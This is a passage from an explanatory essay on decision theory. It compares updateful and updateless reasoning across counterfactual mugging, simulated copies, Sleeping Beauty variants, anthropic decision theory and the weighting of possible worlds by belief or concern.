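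### Other ways to keep the update

Fallenstein also mentions a third rule, under which you drop a world only if no policy would give you your present history there. Every world in the button table has the button under one policy or the other, so you drop none of them and refrain. In the transparent box problem, you also keep both worlds, and you leave the thousand. But in counterfactual mugging, nobody in the heads world hears "tails" under any policy, so you drop that world and refuse to pay. Of the three rules, this one best avoids the errors above while still updating on something.

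Fallenstein rejects this rule as ad hoc, partly because it depends on which actions you count as available. Adding an option that nobody would ever choose might make an excluded world match the observations and bring it back into the calculation. This is a reasonable complaint about the rule's justification, but it doesn't show the rule giving a bad answer. So Fallenstein's conclusion that trying to update in general is "just hopeless" is stronger than the button case supports.

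One commenter on the button case thought that pressing was still right, at least for someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Another replied that you should ask what you would commit to before the story begins. A commitment to take one box makes the predictor likely to put a million dollars in it, while a commitment to press the button leaves humanity's chances unchanged and, half of the time, leaves you worse off by 1. This test separates the cases correctly, but it assumes that the ex ante standpoint is the right one, which a defender of updating may deny.

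A third commenter asked whether you could care less about worlds without you while still caring about them somewhat. Suppose you multiply the value of worlds where you don't have the button by k. Pressing then scores 494.5 + 5k and refraining scores 5 + 495k. You refrain only if k is above about 0.999, so with these stakes even a very slight discount leads you to press. The commenter also suggested letting observations change how much you care about yourself but not how much you care about everyone else. This works better here because humanity's survival then contributes 500 to both options, and the personal cost counts against pressing.

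*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining EDT with updating. An agent that does this presses the button, but before Omega's experiment begins, it would prefer to commit to not pressing it. A commenter on the post worried that most such agents would long ago have modified themselves to stop updating, and found it odd that so few would still update if updating were philosophically correct. This rarity isn't much of an objection by itself, because an agent might stop updating to serve its earlier goals while still thinking that updating gives the right beliefs.

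## Treating a prediction as a simulated copy of the agent

If Omega predicts your choice in counterfactual mugging by simulating you, the heads world contains a simulated person who has your memories, hears the same announcement and gets the same request. Because that person shares your observations, the heads world, which has so far been a non-matching world, is now a matching one, and updating doesn't remove it. An updateful agent that can't tell whether it is the real person or the simulation may have reason to pay after all.

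### One person asked and one simulated

The idea comes from the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where the box that may hold the million is opaque. Aaronson gave an early version in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), arguing that if the predictor runs a simulation of you, your decision can affect what is in the box without any influence going backwards in time. He adds that how your free will could influence the simulation's output is no more mysterious than how it could influence your own brain's output.

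FQxI's *Outside the Box*, an article from an organization that supports research in physics, credits the idea to several researchers, including Aaronson and Radford Neal, and concludes that you should always assume you are the simulation. The argument needs much less than that. Let c be your credence that you are the simulation. If you are, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it, which is worth $1,000,000 to the person outside. If you aren't, leaving the other box costs you $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better whenever c is above 1 in 1,001. With equal credence in each possibility, as Cooper and colleagues calculate, it is better by

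0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

This approach is still CDT. A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that a theory that accepts influence on the past should no longer be called CDT. The reply was that the simulation runs before the predictor decides on its prediction, so the simulated agent influences the prediction in the normal forward direction. The approach changes only what the agent believes about where it is.

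The same reasoning works for counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega simulates you only if the coin lands heads. Each world then holds one instance with your history, so you give half your credence to being the real person and half to being the simulation. These are the same weights UDT gives the two worlds, so paying is again worth $4,950.

If Omega runs the simulation before it tosses the coin, the tails world holds two instances, one of which is a simulation whose answer won't matter. Under SIA, you give a third of your credence to each of the three instances, and paying is worth $3,300. This is $4,950 divided by the expected number of instances, 1.5, so the choice is the same. A CDT agent that uses SSA with the narrowest reference class gives only a quarter of its credence to being the real person. It also pays here, but at other stakes it can pay when the policy of paying loses money ex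 ante. If the prize were $60, that policy would lose $20 ex ante, yet this agent would value it at 0.25 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $60 = $5.

This argument assumes that the simulated instance cares about the money the real person gets. Suppose that, if you are the simulation, you value each of those dollars at k dollars. Paying is then worth −$50 + $5,000k, so you pay only if k is above 0.01. An agent that cares only about what happens to the instance making the choice has a k of zero and refuses. UDT scores the heads world by how much the agent's utility function values the real person's $10,000, regardless of which instance does the calculation.

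### Predictors that leave no room for doubt

Nesov describes Omega as honest, which is a problem for the simulation account because Omega falsely tells the simulated person in the heads world that the coin landed tails. If you believe Omega is also honest with the people it simulates, you can infer from the announcement that you are real, and you keep your $100. So the account works only if Omega is willing to mislead its simulations.

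A predictor might not simulate anyone. In the card game, Bob works out what Alice would do with each card without simulating a copy of her looking at it. Suppose Omega simulates you on heads with probability s, and otherwise reaches an equally accurate prediction by general reasoning. Under SIA, your credence in being the simulation is s / (1 + s). With Nesov's stakes, a CDT agent pays only if s × $10,000 is more than $100, so s must be above 1 per cent. If the prize were $200, s would have to be above 50 per cent. The policy of paying would still be worth $50 ex ante, whatever the value of s, so a UDT agent would pay even if it were certain that Omega never simulates anyone.

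Some defenders of the simulation account think a reliable predictor has to simulate you. You could make your choice depend on anything you remember, such as whether your first teacher's surname had an odd number of letters, so a predictor that is right about everyone seems to need a model containing all your memories. But few people base their choices on such details. Someone who knows you will compare expected values and act on the result can predict your answer to Omega without knowing anything about your teachers.

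The account also fails if a copy could tell that it is a copy. Suppose you know that Omega's simulated rooms have a faint green tint, and your room has none. An updateful CDT agent concludes that it is real and refuses to pay. If Omega allows for the tint and still correctly predicts what you would do in an untinted room, the prize depends on your answer here, and a UDT agent pays. If Omega just copies the answer from the tinted room, the best policy is to pay in tinted rooms and refuse in untinted ones, but then Omega is no longer predicting what the real person does. As long as the prediction is accurate, a UDT agent pays whether or not the copy can recognize its situation.

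### Dependants

One response is to treat every predictor as if it contained copies of you, whether or not it does. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps you should identify with anything that will act exactly as you do, because what matters is how a thing behaves, not how it works inside. They then ask whether there are always reasonable self-locating beliefs that make the best ex ante policy acceptable to a CDT agent.

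In this model, the agent chooses a policy. The main version has only one observation, so a policy is a single probability distribution over actions. The world contains *dependants*, things whose behaviour depends on the policy. Each has a *dependence function*, which takes the agent's policy as input and returns the probability that the dependant takes each action. The world moves through a series of states. Each state belongs to one dependant, whose action determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. The final state determines the agent's utility. A dependant whose function returns the policy unchanged is in effect a copy of the agent, and the real agent is modelled this way too.

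A policy is *compatible* with CDT and a given set of beliefs if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. With exact copies and thirder beliefs, the best ex ante policy is always compatible with CDT. So if you can replace a predictor with simulations that behave the same way, you can apply this result to problems involving that predictor.

In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth $750,000 ex ante and taking both is worth $251,000. You can model this predictor as one that first flips a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. You might then be in any of three places: the real problem after heads, the real problem after tails, or the simulation. A thirder gives each a credence of 1/3, so taking one box is better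 by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. A halfer gives the simulation a credence of only 1/4, but taking one box is still better.

### Dorothea and Theodora

In the next example from Cooper and colleagues, a twin who thinks in a similar way replaces the predictor. The police have caught Dorothea and her twin Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by refusing to testify against the other, or defect by testifying. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora has to choose twice, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first occasion, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times.

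Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly as this formula describes if, at each waking, she ran three independent simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Over two wakings, that makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder Dorothea gives credence 1/7 to being the real one.

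If she is the real Dorothea, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is one of the simulations, her choice changes the majority only when the other two disagree. In that case, cooperating makes Theodora more likely to cooperate at that waking, and the real Dorothea gains 3 if Theodora cooperates at both wakings. The loss and gain balance when p is about 0.36 or 0.88. Always defecting is also compatible, because one simulation can't change the majority if the others are certain to defect.

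From the ex ante point of view, Dorothea's expected utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². (One line of the paper leaves out the square.) The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. Always defecting is worth 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth only 1.68, the lowest of any policy. The beliefs allow her to follow either the best policy or the worst.

Something similar can happen in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, and on heads runs two simulations and awards a prize of only $100 if both of them pay. Before the coin flip, the policy of paying has an expected value of −50 cents. But a CDT thirder who expects to pay has a credence of 2/3 in being a simulation whose payment secures the prize, so paying seems worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33. Refusing is also consistent with the agent's decision theory, but its beliefs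 give it no reason to switch, so it would keep paying every time. A UDT agent compares the two policies and refuses.

### What the dependence function has to be like

Cooper and colleagues develop four ways to assign the beliefs, and each places its own requirement on the dependence functions.

| Method | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed number of simulations | a polynomial in the action probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients | every best ex ante policy is compatible |
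| more and more simulations | continuous | some compatible policies of the approximate problems approach the best ex ante policies |
| simulations chosen to fit the expected policy | differentiable | every best ex ante policy is compatible |
| weights, without simulations | differentiable | every best ex ante policy is compatible |

The polynomial requirement arises because only a finite number of actions are sampled, but not every polynomial can be produced this way. Suppose a dependant cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1/2. When p is 0, all the simulations defect and the dependant must defect too, so it must defect whenever all the simulations do. But when p is 1/2, all the simulations will sometimes defect by chance, so the dependant can't be certain to cooperate, as the formula requires.

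If a function is continuous but not a suitable polynomial, you can approximate it by running many simulations, recording how often they take each action, and applying the function to those frequencies. The approximation improves with more simulations. The best ex ante policies are limits of compatible ones under any series of approximations. Many poor policies are also limits of compatible ones, but only if you choose an odd enough series.

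The third method lets the number of simulations depend on which policy the agent expects to follow. This is possible because a CDT agent considers only whether to depart from its policy on one occasion, so its beliefs need to be accurate only about the effects of small changes to that policy.

The fourth method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, does not use simulations. It gives each dependant a weight large enough to account for how quickly its behaviour responds to changes in the agent's policy. The agent's credence in being at a particular state is proportional to the weight of that state's dependant multiplied by the expected number of times the state occurs. A separate function translates the agent's action at that state into the dependant's action.

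The paper tests these methods on a second version of the twins' problem. Dorothea now takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No polynomial equals this square root, so no fixed number of simulations reproduces it. Always cooperating is the best policy, worth 2.9, while always defecting is worth 2.1. Both methods for differentiable functions make cooperation compatible, but Dorothea's credence in being herself is 1/3 under the paper's simulation model and 1/6 under its choice of weights.

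The credence of 1/7 in the earlier version isn't unique either. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation at each waking and ignored it, she would behave the same way, but Dorothea's credence in being herself would fall to 1/9. Cooper and colleagues prove that such changes don't affect which policies are compatible. This makes the method more reliable for justifying choices, but it also means the problem doesn't determine what Dorothea should believe about where she is.

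### Where no beliefs will do

If a dependence function jumps, there may be no suitable beliefs. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a demon gives you a bottle of wine. The day before, it predicted whether there was any chance that you would drink the wine, and poisoned it if there was. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The demon's probability of poisoning the wine is 0 if your probability of drinking is 0, and jumps to 1 if your probability of drinking is any higher.

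The best ex ante policy is never to drink. Suppose you are a CDT agent who expects to follow it. If you are the real person, the wine is safe and you would gain 1 by drinking it. If you are somehow part of the demon's prediction, your choice makes no difference, because the real person won't drink regardless of what the demon does. Any credence in being the real person therefore gives you a reason to drink, so the best policy isn't compatible with CDT.

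The proof covers every theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. First, if the problem contains an exact copy of the agent with positive probability, the theory must give some credence to being that copy and treat choosing an action there as making the copy more likely to take it. Second, the theory must give no credence to states that have zero probability under the expected policy. Both conditions are hard to give up. Without the second, for example, you could avoid the wine by believing it might be poisoned, even though you are certain that the demon poisons only the wine of people who might drink.

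A demon that used simulations couldn't behave like this. If it ran one simulation and poisoned the wine whenever the simulation drank, the ex ante value of drinking with probability p would be p − 101p². The best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, because the simulation would then rarely drink and the demon would rarely poison the wine. More simulations would lower the best probability, but no finite number would bring it to zero.

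Cooper and colleagues also assume that each instance randomizes independently, and they show that this assumption is necessary. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated you and put $3 in the box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If you and the simulation randomize independently, picking a box at random gains you 50 cents on average. If your choices always match, any box you take is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But a CDT agent that expects to take neither box thinks that each has an even chance of holding $3. The agent therefore values each box at $1.50 and pays the dollar to take one.

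### Exact copies and agents that decide alike

The simulated person in counterfactual mugging is an exact copy of you, with all the same observations. Other agents may see something different but still act as you do in every relevant situation. Cooper and colleagues call these agents decision-theoretic copies, and don't distinguish them from exact copies in their main model.

The difference matters a great deal to an agent that updates. In one version of the twins' problem, Theodora chooses only once and the twins always decide alike. If they have identical observations, Dorothea can't tell which of them she is. A CDT agent who wants the best outcome for Dorothea gains 3 by cooperating if she is in Theodora's place and loses 2 if she is in her own. With equal credence in each, cooperating is better by 0.5. If the twins instead wear shoes of different colours, and Dorothea knows that hers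 are red, she learns who she is when she looks down. She would then lose 2 by cooperating and gain nothing, so she defects. The twins still decide alike, and both still do better if they cooperate.

Cooper and colleagues mention this case to explain why they allow an agent to give credence to being a dependant whose observations differ from its own. Dorothea would see her red shoes and still give some credence to being the twin in blue ones. This rescues the result but gives up much of the simulation account's appeal. At first the agent only had to admit that it couldn't tell who it was, but now it must choose as if it couldn't tell even though it can.

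UDT treats seeing red shoes and seeing blue shoes as different histories. Suppose that, before you see your shoes, you are equally likely to be either twin. Cooperating whichever colour you see is worth 3, cooperating for only one colour is worth 2.5, and defecting for both is worth 2. You can follow the best policy even when you are certain what colour your shoes are.

### Like decisions on different evidence

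An EDT agent also cooperates in the red shoes, because it treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's. Conitzer's sure-loss bets against EDT agents, mentioned earlier, depend on that kind of evidence and use a variant of Sleeping Beauty.

Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember waking on Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, she can make a bet that wins 22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses 20 otherwise. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, but not in a grey one, she can make another bet that loses 24 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins 9 otherwise.

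| Monday, Tuesday | Prior weight | Sunday bet | Waking bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white, grey | 1/4 | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| white, black | 1/4 | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| black, white | 1/4 | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| black, grey | 1/4 | +22 | −24 | −2 |

If she wakes in a white room, the last row is impossible. Each of the other three rows contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders both give each a credence of 1/3. An EDT agent reasons that white and black are symmetrical, so if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one. She values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. She does the same in a black room, and since she also accepts the Sunday bet, she loses 2 for certain. A CDT agent counts only the current bet, values it at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and refuses.

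The EDT agent has counted the gains from accepting in a black room but not the losses, because she has ruled out the only world where accepting there loses money, the one in the last row. From the white room, this is a non-matching, dependent world, and UDT keeps it in the calculation. The three matching worlds have a total prior weight of 3/4, so the EDT agent's value of 4 contributes 3 ex ante, and the excluded world contributes 1/4 × (−24) = −6. Accepting in both rooms is therefore worth −3. Accepting in only one is worth −1.5, so the best policy is to refuse both times and take only the Sunday bet, which is worth 1.

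Briggs's proof that EDT halfers are safe from sure losses doesn't apply here, because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. An EDT halfer counts instances in her stakes instead of her credences. Conitzer points out that this works only if the instances that decide alike are the same ones that share evidence, which isn't the case in the white and black rooms.

An EDT agent could avoid the loss by refusing to treat a choice in a white room as evidence about a choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if you saw Kim being kind to somebody on her left, you would also expect her to be kind to people on her right. The loss remains even if Beauty is only 99 per cent confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

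The memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black room. The sums are the same, and the twins lose 2 between them. Conitzer is more cautious about calling this irrational, since rational agents in a group can all end up worse off, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike those agents, though, the twins have exactly the same preferences.

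## Whether the weights on worlds express belief or concern

The calculations so far have multiplied each world's utility by its prior weight without specifying what the weight measures. The usual view is that only one possible world is real, and a world's weight is how strongly you believe that it is the real one. On this *belief reading*, there is only one of you at the front door, and you don't know whether you are about to get wet. On the *concern reading*, all the possible worlds are real, and a world's weight is how much you care about what happens in it. You have an instance at the door in every matching world, and some of those instances are about to get wet.

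### Four meanings of a weight

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers both of these readings and two more, and finds a problem with each.

| What exists | What the weight measures | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| one world | belief about which world is real | which world gets to be real seems arbitrary, and since most possible worlds are lifeless, we would be very lucky to be alive |
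| all worlds | belief about which world you are in | before any observation you have no reason to favour one world, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| all worlds, to different degrees | how real the world is | which worlds are more real seems arbitrary, and you know nothing about what decides it |
| all worlds | how much you care about the world | this is arbitrary too, but perhaps values are allowed to be |

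All four have the problem that a prior should represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains information. A popular choice treats the world as the output of a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program) given random input. Simple worlds then get more weight because random input is more likely to produce a short program than a long one. But somebody has to choose the machine. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, points out that on some convoluted machine, a very short program describes the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. The choice of machine stops mattering with unlimited evidence, but an agent has to decide whether to open the door to that room with the limited evidence it has.

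Dai also considers whether evolution could have built a sensible prior into our genes. This only moves the problem back, because evolution would have needed its own prior to learn from. He leans towards the concern reading because arbitrariness is easiest to accept there, though he admits that it may just add another hard problem to those already called "values". The post *PSA* (2026) objects that the concern reading seems unmotivated, since our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences. It proposes dropping the weights and adding up what happens in every world, using numbers for which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. But such a sum can depend on the order of its terms, so somebody would have to choose the order instead of choosing the machine.

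A commenter on Dai's post asked why you shouldn't pick a prior on which everything works out as you would like, if the weights are a matter of taste. The reply was that you can't choose how much you care about each world, any more than you can choose your utility function. If somebody proved to you that all possible worlds are real, would you put all your money into lottery tickets for the sake of the worlds where you win? If you would carry on much as before, you already care more about simple worlds.

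The commenter thought this was a good point, but he also appealed to experience, saying that he had tried wishing for things when he was younger and it hadn't worked. Experience can't settle the matter alone, because wishes start working tomorrow in some of the worlds that match his memories. He can neglect those worlds only if his weights already favour worlds that stay regular, whether the weights express belief or concern.

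The concern reading also suits the most ambitious version of Dai's 2009 design. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed a "Level IV" multiverse, where every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai suggests this as the default setting for a general decision theory. The agent would have preferences over all mathematical structures, and would try to improve the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. Dai suggests this setting because we can't rule out that all these structures exist. He adds that we might care about mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically.

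### When the two readings agree

If total value is a weighted sum over worlds, the same weights lead to the same act under both readings. In the umbrella example, the dry world without a warning has three times the weight of the rainy one. You can say that dry weather is three times as likely, or that you care three times as much about your instance in the dry world. Either way, you leave the umbrella at home. Matolcsi describes the choice in the second way, saying that by taking an umbrella he helps the versions of himself who will face rain and inconveniences the others.

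You can't tell from an agent's choices whether the weights express belief or concern, because the choices depend only on the products P(w) · U(w, f). If you double the weight of one world and halve all its utilities, every policy gets the same score as before.

The readings differ over what would justify changing the weights. Someone whose prior puts high weight on Bigfoot being next door has made a mistake on the belief reading, but has unusual values on the concern reading. As a result, people who accept the concern reading may adopt weights that they would never have accepted as beliefs.

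In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi distributes only about 0.1 per cent of his concern among worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. Most of the rest goes to worlds that stand out in other ways, such as the most dramatic or the most beautiful. He sees objects falling at the same rate and no dragons, and the most dramatic world probably doesn't look like that. So he guesses that people with ordinary-looking surroundings control only about a quarter of 0.1 per cent of what happens in these other worlds. These worlds then contribute 0.999 × 0.00025, or about 0.00025, to his total influence, compared with 0.001 from the simple worlds. Their share is therefore 20 per cent. He cuts it to 1 per cent after considering, among other things, how little he knows about what would help such worlds, and concludes that he should maybe call his grandparents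 a bit more often.

Matolcsi says the numbers are made up, but the example shows how an agent can start with very strange weights and still act normally, because its present action has little effect on the worlds it cares about most.

### One cathedral is enough

The weighted sum is a special case of Dai's design. In the general design, the agent has a utility function over whole lists ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, where E₁ is the complete history of the first world, E₂ of the second, and so on. This function need not give each world a separate weight.

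Suppose two worlds, A and B, both exist. You are in A and can pay for a cathedral or a hospital. B contains no instance of you with your history, and nothing there depends on what you do. Having a cathedral in at least one world is worth 10 to you, and a second cathedral adds nothing. A hospital in A is worth 3.

| Your choice in A | B has a cathedral | B has no cathedral |
|---|---|---|
| cathedral | 10 | 10 |
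| hospital | 13 | 3 |

You should build the hospital if B already has a cathedral, and the cathedral if it doesn't. If you aren't sure, you should build the hospital when the probability of a cathedral in B is above 0.7. You can't visit B, but you might be able to work out what is there by studying its program.

B is an independent world. In earlier cases, such worlds cancelled when the rest of the policy stayed fixed, but B doesn't cancel here because its history changes how much a cathedral in A is worth. This violates the fifth condition for agreement with updating, which is that total value is a weighted sum over worlds. An agent that ignores B and considers only whether A has a cathedral will always build one.

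The belief reading also recommends building the cathedral. If only one world is real, you know from your history that it isn't B, so reality contains a cathedral only if you build one. With equal prior weights, building the cathedral adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to your policy's value and building the hospital adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, whatever B contains. So the two readings can recommend different acts to people who describe their wish in the same words.

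An updateful agent could still build the hospital if it believed that A and B both exist. It would treat them as two regions of one large world, and it could tell from its memories that it isn't in region B, but not that B is unreal. So the disagreement in this example is mainly about what exists.

Wanting variety across worlds can also give you a reason to randomize. Suppose that B does contain an instance with your history, who faces the same choice, and that a hospital in either world is worth 3. If you both build cathedrals, the result is worth 10, and if you both build hospitals, it is worth 6. But if you each build a cathedral with an independent probability q, the expected value is

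10 · (1 − (1 − q)²) + 6 · (1 − q),

which reaches 10.9 at q = 0.7. With a weighted sum, one instance per world and no predictors, randomizing could never beat the better of the two acts.

### Total, average and selfish values

Caring about worlds also involves deciding how to count the people in them. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows that this decision affects which bets an agent should make when matching worlds contain different numbers of instances of the agent. His anthropic decision theory applies UDT to such cases. The agent keeps the probabilities an outsider would give to the worlds, works out which agents' decisions are linked to its own, and picks the option that is best by its own values.

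For identical copies, the link is that they all make the same decision. Agents that aren't identical can use a *self-confirming linking*, a restriction on their joint decisions that comes true if they all believe it. "We will choose the same" can be self-confirming for two agents with the same goals, but "we will choose differently" is not if believing it leads both to the same choice.

In Armstrong's version of Sleeping Beauty, she can buy a coupon at each waking for £x, and it pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up the gains of all her wakings, buying is worth

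½ · 2(1 − x) − ½ · x,

so she should pay up to £2/3. If she takes the average over her wakings, the factor of 2 disappears, and she should pay only up to £1/2. These are the prices that a thirder and a halfer would accept if each considered only the current coupon, but both calculations give heads and tails a probability of one half.

The most Beauty will pay also depends on how many people her average includes. Adding 10 bystanders raises it to about £0.65, and it approaches £2/3 as the number of bystanders grows. Armstrong compares this with how the choice of reference class changes probabilities under SSA, but here the change comes from whom Beauty cares about.

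Selfish values are harder to define. Suppose heads creates either Beauty or an otherwise identical woman called Snow White, with equal chances, and tails creates both. A *physically selfish* Beauty cares only about the particular person she is, so she is indifferent to the heads world that contains only Snow White. Buying is then worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x, and she would pay at most £2/3. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty cares only about herself on tails, but on heads she cares about whichever woman exists, since that woman would be psychologically identical to her. Buying is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she would pay at most £1/2.

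### The presumptuous philosopher

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a thought experiment to show how strange the self-indication assumption (SIA) can be. In it, physicists think the universe is equally likely to contain a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and they are about to run an experiment to find out which. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because SIA already makes the larger universe nearly certain.

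This works only if the larger universe contains more philosophers in the same situation. Armstrong assumes one philosopher in the small universe and T = 10²⁴ in the large one. A ticket costs x and pays 1 if the universe is large. Either all the philosophers buy a ticket or none do.

| The philosopher's values | Counted if large | Counted if small | Longest odds on "large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| total welfare | T(1 − x) | −x | T to 1 |
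| average over the philosophers | 1 − x | −x | 1 to 1 |
| average over all observers | (1 − x)/10¹² | −x/10¹² | 1 to 1 |
| psychologically selfish | 1 − x | −x | 1 to 1 |
| physically selfish | 1 − x | −x/T | T to 1 |

Averaging over all observers gives even odds because, in each universe, one observer in a trillion is a philosopher. The last row assumes that the small universe's only philosopher is equally likely to be any of the T people in the large one. By Armstrong's own definitions, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds only if psychologically selfish, though he says this of selfish philosophers in general.

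Suppose the experiment, which is of a kind that is wrong one time in a thousand, reports that the universe is small. A philosopher who was betting at even odds will now bet on the small universe at up to 999 to 1. One who cares about total welfare will still bet on the large universe, at odds of up to about 10²¹ to 1. He can agree with the physicists that the small universe is 999 times as probable, but he bets the other way because a trillion trillion philosophers win together if the report is wrong. Armstrong thinks this is no stranger than maximizing expected utility in other cases with huge utilities and tiny probabilities.

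Armstrong treats the doomsday argument in a similar way. That argument uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out soon, because you would be more typical of a short human history than of a long one. Suppose humanity is equally likely to total 100 billion or 1,000 billion people. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives to the larger total, and another pays £1 on an unrelated coin toss. Both coupons have an even chance of paying out, yet someone who cares about average welfare values the second 5.5 times as much as the first. They act as if they feared doom only because a pound adds less to the average when more people share it.

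Matolcsi gives a case where the answer lies between the extremes. Two equally plausible theories both predict a million worlds. On theory A all of them can support life, and on theory B only one can. SIA gives B odds of about one in a million. Matolcsi instead divides his concern among several averages, with a weight of 0.5 on the average over the habitable worlds of both theories together and 0.05 each on the averages for A alone and B alone. Nearly all the habitable worlds belong to A, so B gets about 0.05 of the total weight of 0.6, and he bets as if its probability were 8.3 per cent. He finds this figure about right, but he chose the weights with such intuitions in mind, so it is weak evidence for the method.

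### High stakes in unlikely worlds

Large stakes can outweigh small weights even when each world has only one instance. Suppose two matching worlds have weights of 0.001 and 0.999. One act gains 1,000,000 in the first world and nothing in the second, and another act gains 1 in the second world and nothing in the first. The first act scores 1,000 and the other scores 0.999.

An unlikely world with a large stake can determine the choice whether or not the agent updates, because updating multiplies both acts' scores by the same number. So anyone who objects to this is objecting to expected utility, not to UDT. UDT does count more worlds in which a large stake could arise, because it includes worlds that don't match the agent's observations but depend on the act.

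The result may feel different on the two readings. If the weights express belief, you almost certainly give up 1 for nothing, whereas if they express concern, someone really gains the million, but in a world you care about only a little.

If utilities have no upper limit, the weighted sum of utilities may not exist. Suppose the worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., world n has weight 1/2ⁿ, and an act gains 3ⁿ there. World n then contributes 1.5ⁿ, so each world adds more than the one before it and the total is infinite. Observations that exclude the first thousand worlds don't help, because the rest still add up to infinity. If two acts both have infinite value, the formula can't rank them. When the infinite part comes only from independent worlds, you can still compare the acts by subtracting one act's utility from the other's in each world before summing.

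A limit on utility gives more general protection. If all utilities lie between 0 and 100, worlds with a combined weight of 0.001 can change a policy's score by at most 0.1. Armstrong notes that anthropic decision theory can handle infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded, whereas SIA breaks down when the expected number of observers is infinite. He says a finite number of options would also be enough, but this fails when two options both have infinite value.

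Matolcsi places a separate limit on each of the ways he weights worlds. He gives existing religions about 1 part in 10,000 of his influence, and a promise of infinite reward can't raise that share. A drawback is that if he learns that space contains a hundred times as many stars as he thought, filling all of it with joy is worth no more to him than before, so each star counts for a hundredth as much.

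Dai considers what happens to someone who accepts no such limit. He starts from Bostrom's argument, in *Astronomical Waste*, that every year of delay in settling the universe loses an enormous number of good lives, although ensuring that settlement eventually happens matters more than speed. In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, Dai (2014) asks whether this loss might be too small to matter, since other possible universes could support far more computation than ours. He uses Bostrom and Toby Ord's "Moral Parliament", in which your conflicting values are like delegates who vote and trade votes.

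For example, suppose you have two delegates with half the votes each, one a total utilitarian and the other representing your family and friends. The universe is equally likely to have room for 1 unit of good lives or for 1,000,000. Before they know which, the utilitarian offers all its votes in the small universe for an extra 1 per cent of the votes in the large one. If influence is proportional to votes, it gives up 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and gains 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 5,000. The other delegate cares equally about its share of the votes in either universe, so it gladly accepts 50 per cent more in the small one for 1 per cent less in the large one. If you then learn that the universe is small, under the deal you should look after your family and friends and ignore the astronomical waste. A utilitarian delegate that updated would want its votes back, just as an updateful agent wants to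 keep its $100 after the coin lands tails.

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai describes the disappointment a utilitarian might feel on finding that our universe isn't larger, and returns to this idea of trading influence here for influence in richer universes. Dai also mentions that people might reach those universes more directly. If every mathematical structure exists, richer universes probably contain many simulations of ours, and the people inside might be able to leave some of them, for instance by exploiting a software flaw. The simulated people share our observations, so these are matching worlds. If they have a combined weight of one in a million but a trillion times our resources, they count about a million times as much as everything else to a total utilitarian with no upper limit on utility. With a limit, they could change a policy's score by at most a millionth of the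 range of possible utilities.

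## Arguments over counting worlds the evidence has excluded

People disagree about whether a world should keep any weight once your evidence has excluded it, whether that weight expresses belief or concern. Everyone counts the worlds that match your observations. Even an updateful agent that can't tell whether it will rain weighs the rainy world against the dry one. Independent worlds seldom change a choice. Nearly everyone also agrees that if you could commit, before Omega tossed the coin, to paying it, you should. The dispute is mainly about someone who made no commitment, has heard "tails", and must decide whether the heads world is a reason to hand over $100.

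### What you would have agreed to beforehand

The best-known argument for paying has two premises:

1. Before the toss, you would have bound yourself to pay if you could.
2. A sound theory of choice doesn't depend on binding. If it would have you bind yourself to an act, it should also recommend that act when you had no chance to bind yourself.
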